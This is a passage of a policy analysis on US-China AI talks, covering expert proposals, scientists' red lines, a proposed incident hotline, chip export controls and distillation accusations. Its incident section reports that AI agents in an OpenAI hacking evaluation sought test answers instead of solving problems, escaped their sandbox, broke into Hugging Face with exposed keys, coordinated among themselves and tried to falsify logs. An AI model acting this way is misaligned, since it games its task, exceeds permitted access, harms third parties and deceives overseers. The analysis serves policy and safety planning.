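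McGuire predicted before the May summit that nuclear weapons were "likely a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military capability. The Shenzhen pledge would prove him wrong only if it made at least one of the two militaries give up such an advantage.

A vague pledge could make an accident more dangerous. If Chinese commanders believe that an American always approves a major attack, they may mistake an attack caused by a malfunction for a deliberate one. The two governments could reduce this danger by publishing the same sentence in English and Chinese, then explaining to each other in general terms how their officers approve an operation.

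Sun Chenghao wants other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to join the Lima pledge. He would also add detailed methods for assessing and controlling risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. A meeting between Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, would be an obvious place to propose extending the pledge, and the three met in Shenzhen in November.

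### Chinese and American agendas

Chinese and American experts have proposed some of the same subjects, but with different conditions. The Chinese proposals in the table come from essays published around Trump's visit in May and from an article for HK01 by Li Yan, director of CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, after the September summit.

| Who | Main proposals | Conditions or limits |
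|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian | Testing methods, exercises, terminology, incident communication | Narrow subjects only; a sweeping framework is unrealistic |
| Sun Chenghao | A stronger nuclear pledge; loss of control, terrorism, jobs, climate, public health | Red lines that both sides accept |
| Cai Cuihong | Testing methods, incident reports, cyberattacks, fraud, detection of faked content | Reciprocity; a role for developing countries |
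| CICIR and Li Yan | Risk warnings, incident notices, red lines, common standards, research exchanges | No use of "national security" to cut AI supply chains |
| Bessent | Testing before release, human judgment, incident alerts | No illusions about differences; America must stay ahead |
| Chan and Sheehan | Selective sharing, tests for loss of control, sandboxes | No need for binding limits at the start |
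| McGuire | Preventing the release of models with dangerous capabilities | No talks on export controls, which Washington should tighten |

The proposals overlap most on testing, incident alerts and human control of nuclear weapons. Xiao and Chan would both start with limited subjects. The Chinese essays do not state government policy, and the writers had good reason to sound constructive during a summit. CICIR's support for notices and red lines is the most significant because CICIR is linked to a ministry that has reason to guard information about Chinese networks.

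Export controls divide the two sides most sharply. McGuire would tighten them and keep them out of the AI talks. Li calls it irresponsible for a country to use technology as leverage or stretch the idea of national security to block AI supply chains. Thorbecke reports in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times) that a social media account linked to CCTV has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

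The Chinese experts also want a longer agenda. Li hopes for as many cooperative projects as possible, while American proposals focus on dangers. The September texts mention both "risks and benefits", so Beijing can argue that Washington has already accepted the wider scope. Jobs would be a sensible addition, because both governments face public fears about them and officials could compare policies without revealing anything about their countries' best models. Research exchanges would need much more care, since they could help China catch up.

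The two governments also disagree about who should write the rules. Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Cai also objects to a closed club of technological powers. But Trump has rejected global regulation. The negotiators could avoid this dispute at first by recording their work as a bilateral exchange and letting each government report on it to the United Nations as it wishes.

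American experts disagree about what talks can achieve. McGuire thinks talks could build relationships but would not change Beijing's priorities unless the United States first widened its lead. Sheehan hopes for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not yet a suitable model. He cited different views of the risks and a lack of data, and preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. All of them could support an exchange of testing methods, but McGuire would not offer access to chips in return.

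### Unofficial dialogues and their red lines

Experts can discuss ideas that officials are not ready to endorse. Diplomats call meetings of non-officials "Track 2" and meetings that officials attend in a private capacity "Track 1.5". Thorbecke counts about a dozen such discussions on AI between Chinese and Western groups since 2023.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, have produced the most specific proposals. Their Beijing statement of March 2024, whose signatories included Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, set five red lines. No AI system should:

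- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

In its Venice statement of September 2024, the group called for research on verification. Bucknall and colleagues also consider such research one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

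The Beijing statement shows that prominent scientists from both countries can agree on specific dangers, but it does not define how to measure them. Regulators would need a test and a threshold to apply words like "unduly" and "substantially". Depending on how the damage is counted, OpenAI's models may already have crossed the statement's line on cyberattacks when they hacked Hugging Face. A government that adopted the list would have to decide what to do when one of its own companies violated it, which helps explain why neither government has adopted it.

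The line on weapons of mass destruction would be the easiest to make official. Both countries have joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and neither would defend letting AI help terrorists build them. The line on self-improvement would be the hardest, because it could restrict the research that companies hope will produce their next models.

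## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. Both companies are based in the United States, so their engineers could share information directly. If the victim had been Chinese, the two governments would have needed an incident channel like the one they agreed on in September, which still has no published rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither side had said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), the presidents were expected to work out the details in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of that meeting promised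 only greater cooperation on AI.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that he thinks the channel is achievable because the two governments only have to admit that they share some weaknesses, without having to trust each other first (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

### The Hugging Face intrusion

To measure how well an unreleased model could hack, OpenAI ran many copies of it as agents in a sandbox, with some safeguards switched off. Agents went looking for the answers instead of solving the test problems. They got out of the sandbox and onto the internet, found access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. An investigation by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's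 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network.

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about the agents; staff on call advise that the test can continue |
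| 5–7 July | Engineers find that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuild it and resume testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents attacked it, but does not know whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off; OpenAI begins stopping the test within six hours |
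| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI learned of its role nine days after the break-in began and four days after the victim announced it. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know how much the agents were communicating with each other.

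Neither company could have solved the case alone. OpenAI found Hugging Face access keys among files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys during its own investigation and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its records. A US-China channel should therefore let each government ask questions as well as send warnings. A channel that only let governments report their own countries' accidents would have been useless for those nine days, because nobody in the United States knew there was anything to report.

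### What counts as an incident

Experts have suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely one would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both deliberate attacks that use AI and accidents during AI research.

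Triolo's trigger is easy to recognize but would cover many trivial events. Chan's covers the events that matter most, but an agent could spend days inside a hospital's network before anything shut down. A workable rule could combine the two. A government would send a notice when an AI system had entered a computer system in the other country without permission and at least one of these was true:

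- the system supports an essential service, such as hospitals, electricity or payments
- the operator cannot stop the AI
- the other government could reasonably mistake the event for an attack by a state

Two recent cases show how the rule would work. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during a training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. If the website had been Chinese, the event would have qualified, because a foreign agent inside a government system looks like espionage. In October, a security team with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent said that its tests of other companies' models had caused some unintended browsing, with no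 deliberate targeting. If Tencent's account is right, an email between the companies would be enough.

The threshold also has to keep false alarms low. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose American companies and agencies flag 1,000 events a year, of which 5 are grave. Officials use a screen that catches 90% of the grave events and wrongly passes 5% of the others.

- Grave events sent to Beijing: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5
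- False alarms sent to Beijing: 0.05 × 995 ≈ 50

Beijing would get about one alert a week, and only one in twelve would be grave. The screen rarely misjudges an event, but harmless events are so common that false alarms would outnumber real emergencies. Chinese officers would soon stop hurrying to read the alerts.

If specialists reviewed those 54 or so alerts and were as accurate as the first screen, about 4 grave events and 2 or 3 false alarms would remain. This second check would add a delay, and the two checks together would miss about one grave event a year instead of one every two years. The governments could limit these drawbacks by sending everything that passed the first screen to the other side's technical staff as a routine notice, and sending only events that passed the second check to senior officials.

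### Who reports, who decides and who answers

Triolo points out that both governments first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Beijing will probably adopt such a rule, while American companies have no general duty to tell the federal government. Companies should have to report as soon as they suspect a problem, because waiting for proof could take weeks. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and getting around another organization's security. Regulators in both countries could start from that list.

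A duty officer should be able to send a routine notice without approval. A named senior official should have an hour to decide whether to send an urgent one. Sisson says news should reach both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. China would find the one-hour limit hardest to meet, because the CAC, the security ministries and the trade negotiators answer to different leaders. Xi would have to give one office permission in advance to speak to the Americans, since an officer who needed approval from a Party commission could not reply in time.

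Triolo suggests that technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The existing institutions are poorly suited to take the first call about an incident, because CAISI mainly tests models and CnAISDA has no authority over companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American hospitals and utilities deal with cyberattacks, would be a better choice. Its natural counterpart is China's national computer emergency response center. Model testers from CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could be on call to help. Bessent's and He Lifeng's offices should receive copies of the technical alerts, but trade officials should not have to interpret them at night.

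The United States and Russia set up a similar arrangement for cyber incidents in 2013. Their computer emergency teams exchanged technical information, their nuclear risk reduction centers handled urgent notices, and a direct phone line connected senior officials at the White House and the Kremlin.

Both offices also need tools that work during an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyze its attackers' commands with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like hacking. The company used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, and it advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

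### What to send and how fast

The first message should fit on a page and give the time of the event, the kind of system affected, whether the AI is still running, what the sender has done to stop it, and what the recipient should do immediately. It should also state how sure the sender is of each point, because early accounts will often be wrong, especially if the AI hides its activity. Satter writes for Reuters that OpenAI's agents did "extensive research" on covering their tracks, and VOA says they tried to falsify logs. Officials should be able to correct a message without embarrassment.

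A question to the other side needs different information, mainly the times, server names and traces that could match the other country's records. The two sides can compare some of this without revealing it. If each side has a stolen access key, for instance, both can run their keys through the same mathematical function and compare the results. Matching results show that the keys are the same, and a long random key is practically impossible to work out from its result. The message should leave out model weights, working attack code, patients' data, and how an intelligence agency learned of the event.

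Bessent has promised that either government could notify the other "swiftly" but has given no deadline. Reasonable targets would be 15 minutes to confirm receipt, two hours from a company's urgent report to the first message abroad, and an update every 12 hours until the incident is over. A full report could follow within 30 days.

Authentication matters more than it did for older hotlines because AI can imitate an official's voice. The safest method is a written message with a digital signature, verified with keys that the two offices have exchanged in person, followed by a call to a number agreed in advance. A valid signature proves who sent the message, but the message can still be false. The equipment should be separate from ordinary government networks, because an AI intruder on those networks might read or forge the responders' messages. OpenAI's agents, for example, obtained access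 keys for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform.

After the first exchange, the country where the AI is running should stop it, preserve its records and answer questions. The other country should protect its systems and say whether it sees the same traces. Neither should treat the case as closed just because it no longer sees activity from the AI. OpenAI halted its hacking test on 19–20 July but did not stop all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July.

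### The same intrusion in Chinese hospitals

Suppose agents from a similar American test enter a network serving 30 hospitals in Guangdong province early one Saturday. While looking for answers to a test problem, they damage the patient records system. The times in this scenario are invented.

| Time since break-in | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | The agents enter and nobody notices | The same |
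| 5 hours | Records and pharmacy systems fail; hospitals turn ambulances away | The same |
| 8 hours | Investigators trace thousands of automated actions to rented American servers and report a suspected foreign attack | They report the same facts, and the Chinese office sends the evidence to Washington with a question: is this yours? |
| 9 hours | The foreign ministry calls the US embassy, which knows nothing | The American office confirms receipt and asks AI laboratories and cloud companies to search their records |
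| 16 hours | The agents are still active; officials in Beijing discuss retaliating against American networks | A laboratory finds a matching access key in its test files and stops the agents |
| 18 hours | The hospitals disconnect from the internet and switch to paper | The American office explains the source and describes the traces the agents left |
| 36 hours | China publicly accuses the US government | The first hospitals restore their records |
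| 9 days | Another alarm leads the laboratory to discover its role | The two offices are preparing the full report |

With the channel, somebody stops the agents sooner, and Beijing hears another explanation before it decides how to respond. The channel does not prevent the break-in or the first hours of harm.

The last column rests on optimistic assumptions about the laboratory. In the real case, OpenAI took about a day to connect its alarm with Hugging Face. No American law clearly requires a company to search its records at a foreign government's request. If criminals had used a downloaded open-weight model on their own machines, no laboratory would have any records to search. Washington could then say only that it did not know, and Beijing might not believe it.

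Christopher LaRoche raised that problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Straits Times quotes him as saying it is unclear how either government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". The best evidence would be that the agents stopped when Washington said they would. Access to the test records would also help, preferably through outside investigators. OpenAI let METR and the research group Redwood Research examine its agents' behavior and confirmed their figures were accurate. Beijing would probably want to help choose the investigators. Even then, it could not completely rule out an attack disguised as a test.

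### What happened with earlier hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next year, the two countries opened a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. Operators tested it every hour. Each government also gave the other the key tapes needed to read its messages, so neither had to reveal its own secret codes.

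The line proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading toward the area were going to help the ship. An AI incident would call for the same kind of message, explaining an alarming event before the other side guesses at its purpose.

American attempts to reach China in a crisis have gone much worse. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, according to The Straits Times. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. American diplomats in Beijing tried for hours before anyone would talk to them. The two defense ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. But after US forces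 shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin.

Politics was a bigger obstacle than equipment in these cases. Chinese officials often cannot speak until their leaders have agreed on a position, and refusing a call is a way to show anger. Some Chinese strategists also fear that reliable crisis lines would encourage American forces to operate closer to China. That objection applies less to AI accidents, because Beijing would gain little by leaving a runaway American AI agent in a Chinese hospital's computer systems.

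Political disputes have also interrupted routine contacts. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that military talks on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. The memorandum on military crisis communication is meant to help. The two governments agreed in September to sign it but had not finished it in November. It would be a useful model for an AI channel's signatures and deadlines, but the AI channel should not depend on it.

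The closest precedent in subject matter is the cyber agreement that President Barack Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. Each government promised not to hack companies to steal secrets for commercial advantage, and to respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They also created a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for disputes over those requests. Chinese hacking of American companies fell, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The hotline did not settle whether either side was cheating, and an AI channel would not either.

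### How the channel could fail

**Companies and officials may stay silent to protect their reputations.** Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which is already weak abroad. American companies have similar reasons to keep quiet, and local officials anywhere may hope to fix a problem before their superiors hear of it. The two governments could borrow a remedy from aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an unintentional mistake that a pilot reports promptly. The governments could keep notices confidential and agree that sending one does not admit legal liability. Companies should face a much larger penalty for an incident they hid than for one they reported.

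**A warning could expose intelligence.** If American spies noticed a runaway AI agent inside a Chinese company, a warning might reveal that they had access to the company's network. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. Intelligence agencies already write versions of their reports that describe the danger but leave out the source. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia, without giving away its source, that terrorists might attack concerts in Moscow. President Vladimir Putin dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail days before gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall.

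**A government could use a notice to disguise a deliberate attack.** It could blame an agent that had escaped from a test. The channel's rules should say that a notice does not excuse the sender or limit the victim's right to respond. They should also require the sender to stop the activity, preserve the records and answer questions by a deadline. A real accident usually leaves evidence, such as the test's instructions and earlier alarms. A single convincing story would be hard to disprove, but people would soon stop believing the sender if several accidents in a row all hit military targets.

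**Companies may have no duty to report.** Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the governments could easily set up the channel but doubts they will use it effectively. The Straits Times notes that the plan gives private companies no role, although they would usually see an incident first. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is too slow, since OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack ten days after it began. Congress could set a national deadline of 24 hours. Until it does, the White House could ask companies to accept that deadline in their testing agreements with CAISI, though these would bind only the companies that signed them.

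### Signs that the channel works

A channel that nobody uses is hard to judge, because there may have been no incidents or the governments may have hidden them. Regular tests would provide better evidence. Each office should send unannounced test messages, including at night and on public holidays, and record how long the other takes to reply. The two governments could publish the average times without revealing anything sensitive.

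It would be another good sign if officials warned each other about minor intrusions that neither country's press had found, since this would give them practice for a grave one. When journalists or security companies uncover an incident that crossed the border, each government can check whether it received a notice. Several missing notices would show that companies were not reporting incidents or that officials were withholding warnings.

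There is perhaps a 60% chance that the governments will name contact offices and test the line by the end of 2027, and perhaps a 25% chance that one will have used it by then to warn or question the other about a real incident. The most convincing sign of success would be a prompt answer during a dispute over Taiwan or chips, because Beijing has shown its anger in such disputes before by refusing to talk.

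## How disputes over chips and copied models affect the talks

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in foreign data centers. The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the AI Dialogue, so Chinese negotiators discuss shared dangers with an official who is trying to limit their country's compute. In September, three US agencies made their own complaint, accusing six of China's best-known AI companies of copying American models on a large scale.

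### American limits on chips

Until January 2026 the Commerce Department by default refused to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. It now judges each application separately, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Under the terms in the Korea Herald's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, an outside laboratory must test the chips, buyers cannot use them for military purposes, the US government takes a 25% fee, and China can receive at most one H200 for every two that American customers buy. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, estimated that the rules would allow China about two million chips, roughly what a typical American frontier AI company owned.

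Far fewer chips have arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside mainland China.

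Beijing seems to have held up these sales more than Washington did. Chinese authorities approve imports case by case, while Kessler pressed his staff to clear exports faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent attributes the low orders to China's efforts to develop competing chips.

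Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly because data centers there sold computing time to China. The November rule targets this business by requiring a license to ship advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the center will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is very low for a frontier developer, since 750 such chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need roughly ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

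The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a license. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to that list. Chinese companies can still use foreign data centers for systems that only recommend products or content. They can also keep renting capacity inside the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). American officials can monitor those data centers more easily than foreign ones.

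Courts may not uphold the whole rule. The department previously advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing power as a service, WilmerHale notes, and Congress never passed a bill that would have settled the question. But South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have already suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

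China gets fewer chips by smuggling than by renting. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that smuggled chips would provide about 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. The US government has broken up some large smuggling operations. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Charles Sun, 2026) mentions a $160 million network disrupted in December 2025 and a $2.5 billion prosecution announced in March 2026. If the new rule makes renting harder, smuggling will probably become more profitable.

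### Cutting off access to American models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5, over doubts about the model's safeguards. American companies already restricted access from China, so the order mainly affected people elsewhere, including in allied countries. It also showed foreign governments that Washington could cut off their access to AI models as well as chips.

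On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. They alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, through millions of requests to American models. The companies allegedly hid their location behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread their requests over many accounts. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of this.

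The advisory details what each company supposedly took. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They give no date, so it is unclear whether the June suspension hindered Moonshot. They also describe signs of distillation, such as accounts that run around the clock. But their case against each company consists of lists of models and skills, without account records or traffic data that an outsider could check.

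The dates in one of the lists are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September of that year. DeepSeek later updated its models, which could explain why the list includes newer American models, but the stated period would still be wrong.

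The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, but the published figures do not prove this. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a few billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. Still, a small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or write code. Distillation plausibly saved these companies time and money, but the evidence does not show that they needed it to build good models.

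China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times, but still sent He Lifeng to the first AI talks 12 days later. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, thinks future meetings could discuss distillation once the two sides trust each other more.

The recommended defenses against distillation could interfere with safety research. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies suggest that companies secretly switch suspected copiers to a weaker model or alter the answers they receive. Like copiers, a Chinese laboratory testing an American model for dangerous behavior would send thousands of automated requests. If the American company mistook the test for distillation, the laboratory could unknowingly publish results about the wrong model.

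### China's controls on minerals

China's main countermeasure is its control of materials that American factories need. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to tighter chip rules. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, and in October it extended those controls. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium.

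Beijing suspended the toughest measures after Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. In early November, before the new chip rule, it extended the pause on the October rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027. After the rule, it still extended the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licensing rules and the ban on sales to the US military remain. Chinese officials can still slow deliveries without announcing anything, and American officials complain that rare-earth magnets arrive late.

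Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said in September that the United States could not end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in two months and would be back to ask for more, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*.

### The argument for pressure

McGuire believes that Beijing will not accept limits on AI while it thinks it can catch up. In May he put the American lead at eight months, and he estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. He argues that the lead could grow to 18 or 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls. Chinese leaders might then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, even if that meant limits on their own. They would also be more likely to keep their promises, because superior American models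 could help detect cheating.

He thinks it would be reckless for Washington to instead help China catch up and trust it to behave, or to wait for a disaster to change Beijing's mind. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on hotlines and nuclear tests in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis.

The Cold War does not clearly support the idea that a weaker rival bargains more seriously. The Soviet Union accepted the 1963 agreements while far behind in nuclear weapons, but did not agree to limit its long-range missiles until 1972, when it had roughly caught up. A country that is behind may see a limit as a way to keep it behind. McGuire himself reports that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

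### The argument against pressure

Critics say that chip controls confirm many Chinese officials' suspicion that Americans talk about safety in order to contain China. After the November rule, China's foreign ministry spoke of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Officials who have this suspicion will look for a hidden motive in any American proposal to test or limit models.

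Charles Sun argues that chip export controls push private Chinese developers closer to the state. When foreign chips become scarce, companies turn to domestic ones, which local governments subsidize. One development zone in Beijing repays 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30% if it does not. The company then adapts its software to the Chinese chips, which makes switching back expensive. Sun admits that the argument holds only while Chinese chips are good enough to train competitive models.

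Stock prices on 17 November supported part of each argument. Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%, while shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. Investors expected the rule to hurt China's AI developers and help its chip industry.

When the United States allowed sales of H200 chips, China restricted purchases and continued to favor domestic chips. This weakens an argument against the controls, made by the Trump administration, that selling American chips would discourage Chinese rivals from trying so hard to replace them. The controls probably made China's drive for self-reliance more urgent, but lifting them now would not end it.

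### What happened after each change in the rules

If tightening the controls made Beijing bargain, or made it walk away, the talks since 2022 should show a pattern.

| Date | American action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips | No government talks on AI in the next year |
| October 2023 | Tighter controls | Biden and Xi discussed AI a month later; Geneva talks in May 2024 |
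| December 2024 | More chip controls; 140 additions to the export blacklist | Chinese ban on key minerals; no AI talks |
| May 2025 | Dropped Biden's worldwide chip rule, but warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips | Chinese protest; no AI talks |
| September 2025 | Extended the blacklist to subsidiaries | Wider rare-earth controls, then the Busan truce; no AI talks |
| January 2026 | Eased H200 sales | Agreement in May to start an AI dialogue |
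| June–September 2026 | Suspended access to Fable 5; accused six companies of distillation | AI talks on 20 September; incident channel agreed days later |
| November 2026 | Restricted overseas data centers | Threat of countermeasures; presidents pledged more work on AI; no public sign of the planned AI round |

Tighter chip export controls do not rule out talks. The 2023 rules covered weaker chips and many more countries than the 2022 rules, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). A month later, analysts still counted a "meeting of minds on AI" among the results of the Biden-Xi summit, according to South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden summit hit pause on troubled US-China relations*.

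China has usually answered US restrictions with trade measures. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that Washington suspended the rule in November, after trade negotiations in which China also paused its latest rare-earth controls. In Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*, Joe Mazur of Trivium China describes Beijing's policy as "never striking first but always striking back". The policy worked well for Beijing, which has little reason to give up AI talks as well, since restricting minerals hurts the United States more than ending the talks would.

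Loosening chip controls has no better record of bringing about talks. The dialogue came after the H200 decision, but hardly any chips had arrived by then. Julian Gewirtz's explanation, that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos changed minds in Washington, fits the timing better. Chip policy also had little to do with the long gap before the dialogue.

Eight cases, each with several possible causes, cannot settle the argument, but they suggest that talks depend more on whether both presidents want them than on the latest chip rule. Neither approach has produced a limit on AI development. McGuire could fairly reply that nobody has tried his policy, because the controls always had large gaps. If officials enforce the November rule, it will be the closest thing yet to a trial of that policy. His case would look stronger if China responded by sending technical experts to discuss how to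 test models, and weaker if it sent another delegation that mainly complained about chips.

### Safety talks inside a trade negotiation

Diplomats call it linkage when progress on one subject depends on progress on another. China's commerce ministry places the AI Dialogue under the trade consultations, Global Times reports, and the September summit produced a single package covering both AI and trade. Alongside the incident channel, the governments agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and set up a working group on agriculture, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

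Besides keeping AI close to both presidents, this arrangement lets the two governments trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. A promise to staff the incident channel properly would win Xi little at home by itself, but he could approve it more easily alongside a tariff cut. Neither side wants to be blamed for wrecking a negotiation that affects farmers, factories and stock markets.

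But linkage could also turn safety measures into something to trade for concessions on other issues. Suppose Beijing offered to staff the channel around the clock if Washington suspended the data center rule. The United States might get a better channel, but Beijing would have learned to withhold the next safety measure until Washington made another concession. Members of Congress who already distrust the talks would then have good grounds to oppose them.

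The Business Times describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington refrains from new technology restrictions and China keeps minerals flowing. The November rule strained that bargain. So did an American plan, announced on 25 November, for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Several deadlines now fall close together:

- 14–15 December: Trump and Xi plan to meet in Miami
- 10 January 2027: the trade truce and the pause on the October rare-earth controls end
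- 19 January: public comments on the data center rule close
- 27 January: the pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban ends
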